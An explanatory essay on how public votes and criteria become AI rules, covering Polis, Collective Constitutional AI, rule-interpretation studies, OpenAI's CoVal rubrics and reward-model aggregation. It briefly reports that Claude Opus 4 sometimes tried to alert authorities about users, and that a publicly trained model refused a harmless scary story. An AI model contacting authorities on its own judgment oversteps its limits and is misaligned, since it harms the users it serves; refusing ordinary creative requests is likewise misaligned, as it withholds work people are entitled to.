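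For other proposals, the count may be good enough. Some people may want labels on AI-generated posts to avoid scams and others to protect elections, but the same label could serve both. The ministry links the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law that would require online advertisements to disclose any deepfake of a person. Support for labelling is a reasonable argument for that rule even if nobody knows each supporter's reasons, but it is a weaker argument for any particular way of labelling everything else on a platform.

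### Whether anyone measured the reasons

The ministry reports no measure of the reasons behind people's ratings. The closest it comes is a list of ten concerns drawn from the groups' questions to the experts. People asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, whether fines would be larger than the profits from breaking the rules, and how the government could judge what is true without suppressing free speech. The ministry doesn't report how many participants shared each of these considerations or how those participants rated the proposals.

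That makes the changes in support hard to interpret. For example, support for suspending AI systems that break the standards fell from 90.4% to 83.5%. If people had become worried about free speech, the government could let an independent body make the decision. If they had come to doubt that foreign companies would obey, the government would need stronger enforcement powers, which might alarm people worried about free speech.

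Participants gave an average rating of 7.98 out of 10 when asked whether they understood other people's views better after the discussion. But someone can understand another person's reasons without sharing them, and the rating doesn't show what those reasons were.

The assembly could have used the Deliberative Reason Index if its two surveys had included more questions. Participants could have rated statements such as "foreign platforms will ignore our fines" and "officials shouldn't decide what is true", and then ranked several ways of dividing responsibility. The index could then have identified pairs of participants who backed similar arrangements for different reasons.

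Transcripts are another possible source. Goyal and colleagues had a language model label 6,232 statements from an earlier forum on the same platform by whether each supported the proposal and how well the speaker justified it. Groups that expressed more support for a proposal tended to move towards it, especially when members gave good justifications. A similar program could label the reasons themselves, but it would miss those of anyone who stayed silent.

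## Anthropic's constitution written from public votes

Taiwan's ministry turned its survey into broad recommendations. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, went further by training a language model on rules drawn from the public's statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in enough detail to trace some of those statements to the principles used to train the model.

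### Collecting and filtering the statements

The team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this requirement had drawn low-quality responses. The constitution therefore doesn't reflect what people who don't follow AI might want from a chatbot.

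Participants were told that the results would become rules for training an AI chatbot. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements in Polis, and could add their own after 30 votes. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant cast fewer than 40 votes, and so voted on less than 15% of the 275 statements that remained after moderation.

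Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. This could have removed some wants entirely, as happened when developers merged software requests that only partly matched. Huang and colleagues don't report checking for this.

The moderators also dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot had no way to do so. The person who wrote it may have wanted a chatbot that refuses to help criminals, which was possible. The judgment about what was feasible also soon went out of date. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) mentions reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes tried to alert the authorities when a user did something it considered seriously immoral.

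### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Polis's designers explain its calculations in Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), *Polis*. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, a pass as 0 and disagreement as −1, and fills in missing votes with the statement's average. It then finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, uses them to draw a map, and groups people who are close together on it. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups.

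To find statements that every group supports, Polis first estimates the chance that a member of a group agrees. If N members of the group voted on the statement and A of them agreed, the estimate is

P = (A + 1) / (N + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to ½ when nobody in the group has voted. The group-aware consensus is the product of the estimates for all k groups:

P₁ × P₂ × … × P_k

Suppose 98 people in one group and 48 in the other vote on three statements.

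| Statement | Agree in group 1 (of 98) | Agree in group 2 (of 48) | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 | 39 | 87.7% | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Y | 85 | 42 | 87.0% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| Z | 97 | 24 | 82.9% | 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49 |

Y beats X despite having slightly fewer supporters because its support is more even across the two groups. Nearly everyone in the larger group supports Z, but it scores poorly because the smaller group is split. A simple count would give the smaller group much less protection.

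Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest score included was 0.723, a cut-off that would include Y and exclude X. The team chose this length to make training more likely to work, so the cut-off wasn't based on how much agreement is enough. The team left out statements that scored just below it, however much they mattered to their supporters.

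The scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.66 if there are four. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the groups Polis exports can't be reproduced from the votes alone, partly because each update builds on the previous grouping. The paper recommends that organisers redo the analysis when a conversation closes. Huang and colleagues published their data and calculations, so others can do this for Anthropic's conversation.

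### Why votes can't show what people meant

Polis represents each participant as a row of votes. Two people who vote the same way land at the same point on the map and in the same group, whatever they had in mind. If everyone agrees with the statement that answers should be concise, it will score close to 1, even if half of each group wants fewer warnings and the other half wants plainer words. Recruiting more people like them will push the score higher. Small and colleagues point out that Polis doesn't process language, and that the method would work just as well on pictures.

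The two halves would vote differently if somebody submitted a narrower statement, such as "The AI should leave out safety warnings unless asked". Letting participants write statements is therefore an advantage over a fixed survey. In a Taiwanese conversation about the ride-hailing company Uber, its supporters and opponents agreed that fair regulation was important, but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Anyone who read both results would realise that supporting "fair regulation" didn't mean supporting new rules. But a split like this only shows up if someone thinks of the narrower statement, the moderators keep it and enough people vote on it.

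One might expect vague statements to score highest, because everyone can read their own want into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected this too, but found no sign of it. They measure a rule's ambiguity by asking a range of people whether it permits particular cases. If a share p of the judgments on a case are "yes", the disagreement is

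4p(1 − p)

This score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.36 if the split is 90–10, and 1 if it is even. The rule's ambiguity is the average score over all cases. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements didn't get broader support. They seemed to weaken strong agreement rather than win over opponents.

The result is preliminary, because language models generated the cases and simulated the people judging them. The researchers compared the simulated judgments with real ones in only one area, university rules on speech. If the result holds up, vagueness doesn't give a statement a general advantage in a vote. A popular statement can still be vague, and then a developer can't work out what to do from its score.

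### From statements to principles

Three members of the team separately merged similar statements, then discussed and settled their differences. They rewrote each resulting statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", the form that Anthropic's training method uses. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 resulting principles, followed by the 58 in the company's own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlap.

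Two of the statements were "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers". The team combined them into a final principle that favours the response that is "most easily understandable, and that gives clear and concise answers", but nobody voted on the combination. Making an explanation easier for a beginner often means making it longer, so someone who supported only one statement could dislike what the model does to satisfy the other.

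Merging can also widen a request. Three statements were requests for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum", for the AI to express "all sides to a question or political disagreement", and for it to "always present all side of a situation". The resulting principle is a request for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", without the first statement's limit to politics.

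A third principle is "Choose the response that is least scary". Whoever proposed it might have been thinking of an AI that threatens its users, or of frightening content in its answers.

The table gives two hypothetical readings of each principle. The team didn't ask participants which reading they had in mind. The researchers put the second and third requests to their models.

| Principle | A user's request | One reading | Another reading |
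|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable, clear and concise | How does a fixed-rate mortgage work? | Keep it short: answer in two sentences | Make it easy to follow: define the terms and work through an example |
| Balanced, reflecting all sides | Was the moon landing faked? | Balance applies to political disputes: say no | Balance applies to everything: also present the case that it was faked |
| Least scary | Tell me a very scary story about death | The AI itself shouldn't be menacing: tell the story | The AI shouldn't frighten anyone: decline |

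Merging and rewording also discard the vote counts. The team didn't give popular principles more weight or ask participants which ones mattered most. It also didn't say what the model should do when two principles conflict, for example when the most helpful answer is also frightening.

### Training and results

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. In the first, a model answers prompts that invite harmful responses, criticises its answers using a randomly chosen principle, and revises them. The revised answers become training examples. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and its choices guide further training. At both stages, a model interprets words such as "scary" without further input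 from the participants.

The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ test, including age, disability, religion and race. The test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge and reasoning (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

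Paid raters also chatted with both models and chose between their responses. They found the models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the models scored 0 and 22, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The paper's labels for this measure are inconsistent, so it is unclear which model did better.

The Collective Intelligence Project called this a success because the public model was less biased and otherwise performed as well. The result is good evidence that a developer can train a capable model on rules from the public, but it doesn't show whether the participants got what they meant. The raters weren't the people who had written and voted on the statements, and researchers had designed the tests for other purposes. A lower bias score is compatible with many ideas of equal treatment. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure whether the model followed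 its principles.

The sample answers show how the public model resolved some of the ambiguities. When asked for a scary story, it declined, while the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants who didn't want a menacing AI but do enjoy ghost stories would be worse off with the public model. On the moon landing, the public model said plainly that it wasn't faked, and the other model said it had no view. When asked whether climate change is real, the public model said it didn't make such judgments, but then reported the scientific consensus that it is.

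The public model's answers to political survey questions were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' views, across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often. Some people who asked for impartiality may have wanted the model to refuse, while others may have wanted it to discuss political questions and present each side fairly.

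The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest letting participants talk to each other, and showing them examples of a model's behaviour, as OpenAI later did in its public-input survey.

### How consistently models read written rules

He and colleagues, who are mostly at Princeton University, tested how much the meaning of a rule depends on who reads it. They used 56 rules from Anthropic's own 2023 constitution, not the public one, and rephrased each as a command about what a response must do. Five language models then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

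−(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

where p and q are the shares of models answering "yes" and "no". Entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split 4–1 and 0.97 if they split 3–2.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share was over 85% for two of these rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about wanting only to benefit humanity. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a short account of the research by Nadeem, He and colleagues, suggests that such ambiguity could explain why Claude tried to contact the authorities. A model might interpret reporting a user as the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". The paper concedes that it is hard to show that a particular rule caused the behaviour.

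The numbers may overstate the problem for training. A single dissenter counts as disagreement, and many of the conversations probably had nothing to do with equality, so some models may have disagreed about whether the rule applied. In training, the model also has the easier job of choosing the better of two responses. But Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues that also found disagreement, with different interpreters of the same constitution agreeing only 73% of the time.

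The Princeton team borrowed two remedies from law. One was to give all five models the same convention for interpreting a rule, such as reading it narrowly or broadly, much as courts limit judges' freedom with conventions for reading statutes. The team tried 12 conventions on the five most disputed rules. The models generally disagreed the most, or close to it, when they had no convention, but only a few of the conventions reduced disagreement over the rule about benefiting humanity.

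The other remedy copies government agencies, which turn vague laws into detailed regulations. One language model repeatedly rewrote a rule, and a second model judged each version according to the 12 conventions. On 5,000 new conversations, average entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016 for a rule about long-term risks to humanity, and from 0.265 to 0.027 for a rule about torture and slavery.

The original torture rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" such practices, while the new one only forbids it to "promote or condone" them. A neutral account of the Roman slave trade would satisfy the new rule but might violate the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions didn't think the meaning had changed substantially. But anyone who had wanted the AI to speak out against cruelty would have lost that, and the rule became more consistent partly because it requires less.

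He and his colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its makers intended. The problem is worse with a public constitution, which has hundreds of makers. Courts can consult the records of legislative debates, but Polis votes come without reasons. American courts can strike down laws that are too vague to follow, and the researchers single out two public principles, "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable", as offering no clear guidance. Deleting them would prevent arbitrary readings but would also discard whatever their supporters wanted.

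### Whether Polis finds consensus

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that results from Polis can create "illusions of consensus". The leader of a Dutch civic association tried the software and gave it up. It had reported consensus on several statements, but he couldn't see how they were connected or what his group had agreed to do. He thought people reach consensus by discussing things in person. Connor objects that Polis treats consensus as a pattern that already exists in the votes, and that votes on isolated statements leave out the relationships and conflicts in which people form their opinions.

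Polis's team didn't respond to Connor, but its members have defended the design elsewhere. Colin Megill, one of the founders, said in a 2022 interview that most people on social media read and never write. Voting lets everyone take part because, unlike writing a post, it takes almost no effort. In an earlier blog post, he made the more technical argument that banning replies produces a neat table of votes that a computer can analyse at any scale. Small and colleagues add that without reply threads, individuals have less power to drag a conversation off topic.

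These are good reasons to let people vote, especially if the alternative is a forum that a few heavy posters dominate. But people who agree with a statement may still mean different things by it. Discussion doesn't guarantee a shared meaning either, since people who talk for a whole weekend can still back the same option for different reasons.

Some of Connor's own evidence also counts in Polis's favour. When residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, said how they would improve their town, the statements they agreed on most were quite specific. They included calls for a fibre option for internet access (214 agreed, 7 disagreed) and for better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road (612 agreed, 29 disagreed). The bland statements in Connor's article, such as one advocating "better urban planning and transportation options", came from a 2023 experiment in which Polis's team asked Claude to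 write something likely to get consensus.

So agreement on Polis can be specific. The vagueness may have come partly from Anthropic's question. Participants were writing rules for every conversation a chatbot might have, so they were more likely to use words like "respectful", while residents of Bowling Green could name a road.

### What language models add to the votes

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes another project, a pilot that OpenAI funded to gather the public's priorities for governing AI. People wrote statements on Polis, which groups people by their votes. The team added a tool called Talk to the City, which uses language models to extract the arguments from each statement, group the arguments by meaning and label the groups.

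The tool gave two of its groups almost the same name, "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". Analysts who looked at the wording found that one group was mostly about reducing AI's own energy use and waste, while the other was about using AI to protect nature, for example by catching poachers with drones. A government that combined them would think it had broad support for "AI and the environment", but a person who wants AI to use less energy might oppose a new fleet of AI drones.

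Here the language model separated two wants but gave them labels that nearly hid the difference, and a person had to notice it. Like the programs that sort feature requests, the tool provides no information about people who only vote.

The pilot also shows how agreement can shrink when questions become more specific. In the first, open-ended discussion, 307 of 389 statements (79%) got at least 70% agreement. The team then asked a group of young people whether AI should follow universal principles or adapt to local cultures when human rights are at stake. Only two of 51 statements reached 70%. When a group in Taiwan discussed the same question, 43 of 75 statements (57%) reached it. The groups were different, and the team picked the question because it was contentious, so the drop isn't only due to narrower wording.

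In the young people's discussion, a small majority (144 to 106) agreed that in very religious countries, tools like ChatGPT should reflect those traditions in their answers. But the group voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT giving different answers on women's rights depending on the country. Some of those who agreed with the first statement may have been thinking of festivals or food. A developer who saw only the first result could easily build something that most of the group would reject.

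### Giving reasons with the principles

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the new document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Giving the reason for a principle can settle cases that the principle alone leaves open. If the principle about scary responses had added "so that people don't feel threatened by the AI", the model could have told the ghost story. Reasons also provide some of the record of intent that He and colleagues found missing.

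But these reasons are Anthropic's, so a developer who wanted to write a public constitution in the same way would first have to find out why people supported each principle. If their reasons conflicted, writing down one of them would mean taking a side, as Mongin's organisation has to do when it decides whether to build the bridge. That may be better than leaving the choice to a model during training, because people can see the developer's choice and object to it.

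Reasons can be ambiguous too. "To save time", for example, would fit all three wants behind "shorter answers".

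## OpenAI's crowd-written criteria for model answers

OpenAI surveyed people by asking them to compare finished answers, whereas the people who voted on Anthropic's public constitution never saw how a model would apply it. OpenAI wanted to use the results to improve its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document combines hard rules, defaults that users can override, and examples of good and bad answers. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, as the company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

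### The 2025 survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four answers to each request, explained the ranking, rated criteria that OpenAI supplied, and could add their own.

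Participants didn't have to read the Model Spec, so to compare their views with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

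This result doesn't establish 80% support for the Spec. The ranker had to interpret the Spec, and OpenAI concedes that a rule about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to several different rankings. The ranker had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it may have favoured answers that people tend to like, regardless of what the Spec required. Two rankings can also match for different reasons. A participant might rank a refusal last because it sounds preachy, while the ranker ranks it last because it withholds harmless information.

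OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. This method could keep wording that raised agreement for reasons no participant had in mind. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then judged whether people's written explanations supported, contradicted or didn't address each one. This was slower, but the researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the value people would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent.

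Neither method included going back to the participants. OpenAI says it didn't check its final proposals with them, and that its interpretation may not match what they intended.

### Changes OpenAI adopted and declined

One change OpenAI adopted was about political writing. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instead allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or candidate, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

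OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that had considerable support. It rejected political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of mass targeting, and it postponed erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work on safeguards.

"Tailored political content" can describe very different requests. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father wants the assistant to change his mind about a candidate so he can test his beliefs. In another, a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. Someone who supports tailored content because of the first case might be appalled by the second. The assistant can give the father general arguments, but it should decline to tailor its persuasion in both cases, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. That is a good reason to treat the two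 requests alike, but it doesn't show how many of the proposal's supporters wanted each.

The Spec mentions a similar case in which many users and developers had expressed support for a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI responded by exploring ways to allow both erotica and gore. A person who wants to write love scenes may have no interest in gore.

### From rankings to rubrics

OpenAI published a dataset of the participants' criteria in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe how they turned the criteria into rubrics, which are lists of what an answer to a particular prompt should do or avoid.

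After ranking the four answers to a prompt, each participant rated six supplied criteria from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether an answer should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate criteria of their own. Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory, too subjective or largely irrelevant to the prompt. That left about 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts, with an average of 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants per prompt.

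A rubric is more informative than a ranking, which doesn't show whether people preferred an answer for, say, its length, its confidence or its sources. Criteria also let other people check the result. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one rubric had four criteria. An answer from GPT-5 Thinking met all four, and one from GPT-5 Chat met two. One criterion was that the answer should encourage the parent to express unconditional love. If a reader thinks a chatbot shouldn't do this and removes the criterion, GPT-5 Thinking still wins by three to two.

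The researchers released two versions of the dataset. The full version keeps every criterion that survived the cleaning, including those that conflict. To score an answer, they add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest total that any answer could achieve. The weight of a criterion is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

If 16 people give a supplied criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10, so one enthusiast can count as much as 16 people who care moderately. Averaging can also hide a conflict. If eight people rate a criterion 9 and eight rate it −9, its weight is 0, the same as if nobody cared, and only the individual ratings show the split.

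For the core version, a language model reworded every criterion as something to aim for and merged apparent duplicates, with some human review. The goal was to keep up to four mutually compatible criteria per prompt with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts ended up with four. An answer's score is the share of its prompt's criteria that it meets.

### What people meant by "neutral"

The published examples show that participants often wanted neutral answers but didn't always mean the same thing by "neutral." Every criterion in the middle column below had a positive average rating.

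| Request | Criteria in the full version | What the core version keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Would universal basic income help the US economy? | Stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming; give both sides so that the user can reach a conclusion; give both sides so that the answer can reach a conclusion | Give both sides so that the user can reach a conclusion |
| What are the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal? | Use a neutral tone that neither praises nor condemns; stick to the economic advantages; point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | Use a neutral tone; give the economic advantages; mention the effect on gender equality |
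| How can a manager legally avoid hiring women as leaders? | Use a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds; state a clear moral objection | Neither of these |

On basic income, the three criteria differ over who should draw the conclusion. One participant wanted the answer to stay neutral only until the evidence became overwhelming. Another wrote that a response should cover the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion", so the answer itself would reach one. The core version leaves the conclusion to the user. It has some support, because participants on average disliked a "clear, one-sided stance", but a verdict that follows a fair account of both sides isn't one-sided in the same way.

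The choice may not matter much for basic income, where economists disagree, but it would matter for a settled question such as whether the moon landing was faked. The participant who wrote "unless there is overwhelming evidence" had allowed for that case, but the core version dropped the exception.

The polygyny request raises a different problem, because a neutral tone is compatible with almost any content. An answer can list the drawbacks for women without condemning anyone, but participants who wanted only the economic advantages might think that mentioning gender equality at all is taking sides. The core version keeps both the neutral tone and gender equality, so it doesn't give those participants the answer they wanted, even though they might have used the word "neutral" themselves.

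For the hiring request, the core version settles the conflict between a neutral tone and a moral objection by dropping both. But it also makes another criterion stricter, so it isn't a compromise. The full version says the answer should not endorse or repeat sexist stereotypes, while the core version requires the answer to "challenge" them. An answer that explained the law and declined to help would satisfy the original wording but not the new one. Rewriting had the opposite effect in the Princeton experiments on interpreting rules, where it made a rule about torture less demanding.

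The rubric for the parent is the strangest of the published examples. Its core criteria require both a "neutral, non-judgmental tone that avoids expressing personal opinions" and an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These are compatible only if "neutral" describes how the answer sounds and the affirmation doesn't count as a personal opinion. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably not consider such an answer neutral.

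The grader may also have read the criterion loosely, even with the single wording in the core version. GPT-5 Chat's answer left a blank for the family's own belief and stressed kindness and respect, but never said that the relationships were morally equal. It still got the point for affirming that they were.

The researchers' classifiers were supposed to remove contradictory criteria during cleaning, and their example is "be neutral and take a position on one side". This is contradictory if "neutral" means having no position. But a participant could use the word to mean calm and non-judgmental, which would make the request sensible and close to what the core rubric for the parent requires.

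### Testing the rubrics on new answers

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 140 of the prompts with 982 participants. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and saw only prompts they had rated before. The other 297, from 31 countries, were new. Each person ranked three answers per prompt. One was the crowd's favourite from the original study. A language model produced the other two by rewriting that favourite, once to add criteria from the full rubric and once just to make it generally clearer and more helpful.

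When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one slightly over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This held for every version of the rubric. Larger differences in score predicted preferences more reliably.

They then averaged the participants' rankings for each prompt into one crowd ranking and counted how many of the three pairs of answers the rubric put in the same order. The full version matched the crowd on 75% of the pairs and the core version on 76%. These figures are higher than 60% because averaging cancels out much of the variation between people. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90% of the pairs, and the researchers suggest that the core version preserves most of the signal in the full one.

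That is true of the average preference, which is what they measured. But the average can stay the same when a minority's want disappears. Suppose 16 people rank three answers about basic income. Twelve want an answer that presents both sides without a verdict, and four want a verdict.

| Answer | Position for the 12 | Position for the 4 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear account of both sides | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
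| Muddled account of both sides | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Clear verdict | 3 | 1 | 2.50 |

A rubric based only on what the 12 want would rank the answers as the crowd does and score a perfect 1, but it would match each of the four on only one pair out of three. Its score on the individual measure would also be fairly high, since it would predict 40 of the 48 individual comparisons, or 83%.

Suppose the rubric also includes the four people's criterion, with enough weight to rank the verdict above the muddled answer. The rubric would then match each of the four on two pairs instead of one, but its match with the crowd would fall from 1 to 0.67. A developer can therefore score higher on this measure by leaving out what a minority wants.

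This was harder to detect because all three answers came from the crowd's favourite, so for many prompts they probably differed more in detail than in approach. If none of the three gives a verdict, the rankings can't show who cared about getting one.

The original answers were more varied, because OpenAI had generated them to reflect different points of view. On these answers, the full version matched the crowd on 61% of the pairs and the core version on 58%. This is at most weak evidence that the discarded criteria matter more when the answers differ more, because the gap is small, the people who wrote the criteria also produced the rankings, and the target was again an average. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the later ones.

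OpenAI could run a better test with the returning participants, since it knows which criteria they wrote or rated highly the first time. It could pick participants whose criteria the core version dropped, show them one answer that meets the dropped criterion and one that doesn't, and see whether the full version predicts their choices better than the core version does. If it didn't, the core version would have lost little that mattered to them.

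There is some evidence that individual ratings contain information that averages lose. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of people's judgments about harm from AI, found that aligning a model to one person's ratings consistently worked better than aligning it to averaged ratings. When the researchers used only 10 or 20 examples, choosing ones similar to the new prompt also helped with individual ratings, but made no consistent difference with averaged ratings. The researchers suggest that averaging may have removed the informative part.

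### Limits of the design

The criteria that participants wrote themselves are the hardest part of CoVal to aggregate. Participants didn't see each other's criteria, so each one has a rating only from its author. For example, one person wanted answers to include a brief history of basic income, but the other participants were never asked whether they wanted that too. Polis handles this better because participants vote on each other's statements.

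However, showing people criteria can influence what they write, and the six supplied ones may already have done so. A person who had just rated a criterion about a "neutral, non-judgmental tone" had less reason to write "don't lecture me", even if that was closer to what they wanted. The same thing happens when a user votes for an existing feature request instead of writing a new one. OpenAI could measure the effect by having half the participants write their own criteria before seeing the supplied ones, and then passing the new criteria to later participants for rating.

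People also wrote their criteria after reading four answers, which would have drawn their attention to whatever those answers did well or badly. And they could add as many criteria as they liked. The full rubric for basic income has 13, including real-world examples, statistics, academic studies and an introduction to the idea's history, but none mentions length. Hitzig and colleagues point out that an answer that met a full rubric like this would be far too long. If some of the participants preferred short answers, the rubric doesn't show it, and a developer who used it for training would push the model toward longer ones.

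Removing unclear criteria makes the rubrics easier to use, and losing "No resignation form updated," does no harm. But an ambiguous criterion often expresses a real want that needs a follow-up question. By deleting such criteria, the researchers made people's wants look clearer than they were, even in the full version of the data. Readers can't tell from the public data how often participants wrote something that others could read in two ways.

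Most of the criteria also describe what an answer should do without giving the purpose. One exception came from a participant who wanted examples of successful women leaders in order to "dispel antiquated ideas", so a developer could look for other ways to do that. A criterion such as "give a factual reply only" gives no purpose, and could come from someone who distrusts a chatbot's opinions or from someone in a hurry.

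Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and recommend CoVal mainly for research and for finding out why models score differently. For that purpose, the full version improves on rankings because readers can see many of the conflicts and decide how to handle them, which they can't do with only the core version.

### Asking about the choices within an answer

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, which presents a system that breaks an open-ended question into the decisions behind possible answers. The user picks an option for each decision, sees the resulting answer, and can go back and choose differently. For someone who wants a neutral answer about basic income, the decisions might include whether the answer should reach a conclusion and how strong the evidence must be before it does.

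In one part of the study, five students worked with requests from CoVal on which people had disagreed strongly. They compared the four original answers and wrote a description of how an assistant should respond. They then worked through the decisions for the request and revised the description. The full study had 15 participants and also covered philosophy and poetry. Participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore the alternatives.

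Similarly, OpenAI says its own staff can often reach real consensus on the Model Spec, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

The study by Ye and colleagues is too small to show that the revised descriptions were closer to what the students wanted. The students always compared the answers first and used the new system second, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on the same request. The system also selects which decisions to present, and these, like OpenAI's six supplied criteria, could lead people to care about distinctions they would never have raised themselves.

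## Preference datasets used to train language models

OpenAI's participants could write down what they wanted from an answer, but most preference datasets record only which answer a person preferred. What the person wanted is then part of the hidden context, which is anything that shaped their judgment but isn't in the data. A reward model combines these wants into a single score, even though nobody has decided how they should be combined.

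### How a reward model learns from choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score u, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores make the probability 50%, a lead of 0.4 makes it 60%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%.

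The reward model is usually a language model that a developer has adapted to produce a score instead of text. During training, it scores both answers in a recorded comparison, and the formula turns the scores into the probability of the rater's choice. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. The developer then trains a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

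The formula does not account for groups of raters who want different things. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a to b, it treats every rater as having a 60% chance of choosing a.

### Why compromises win

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common. It holds because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number. An answer with more wins overall therefore gets a higher score, even if it loses to a particular rival.

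For example, suppose raters who all want shorter answers compare three answers. Answer A gives only the conclusion, B is short but keeps the warnings, and C is the long original. Sixty percent of the raters want as little to read as possible and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want to keep the warnings and rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

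| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

B wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to each of its rivals. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% would.

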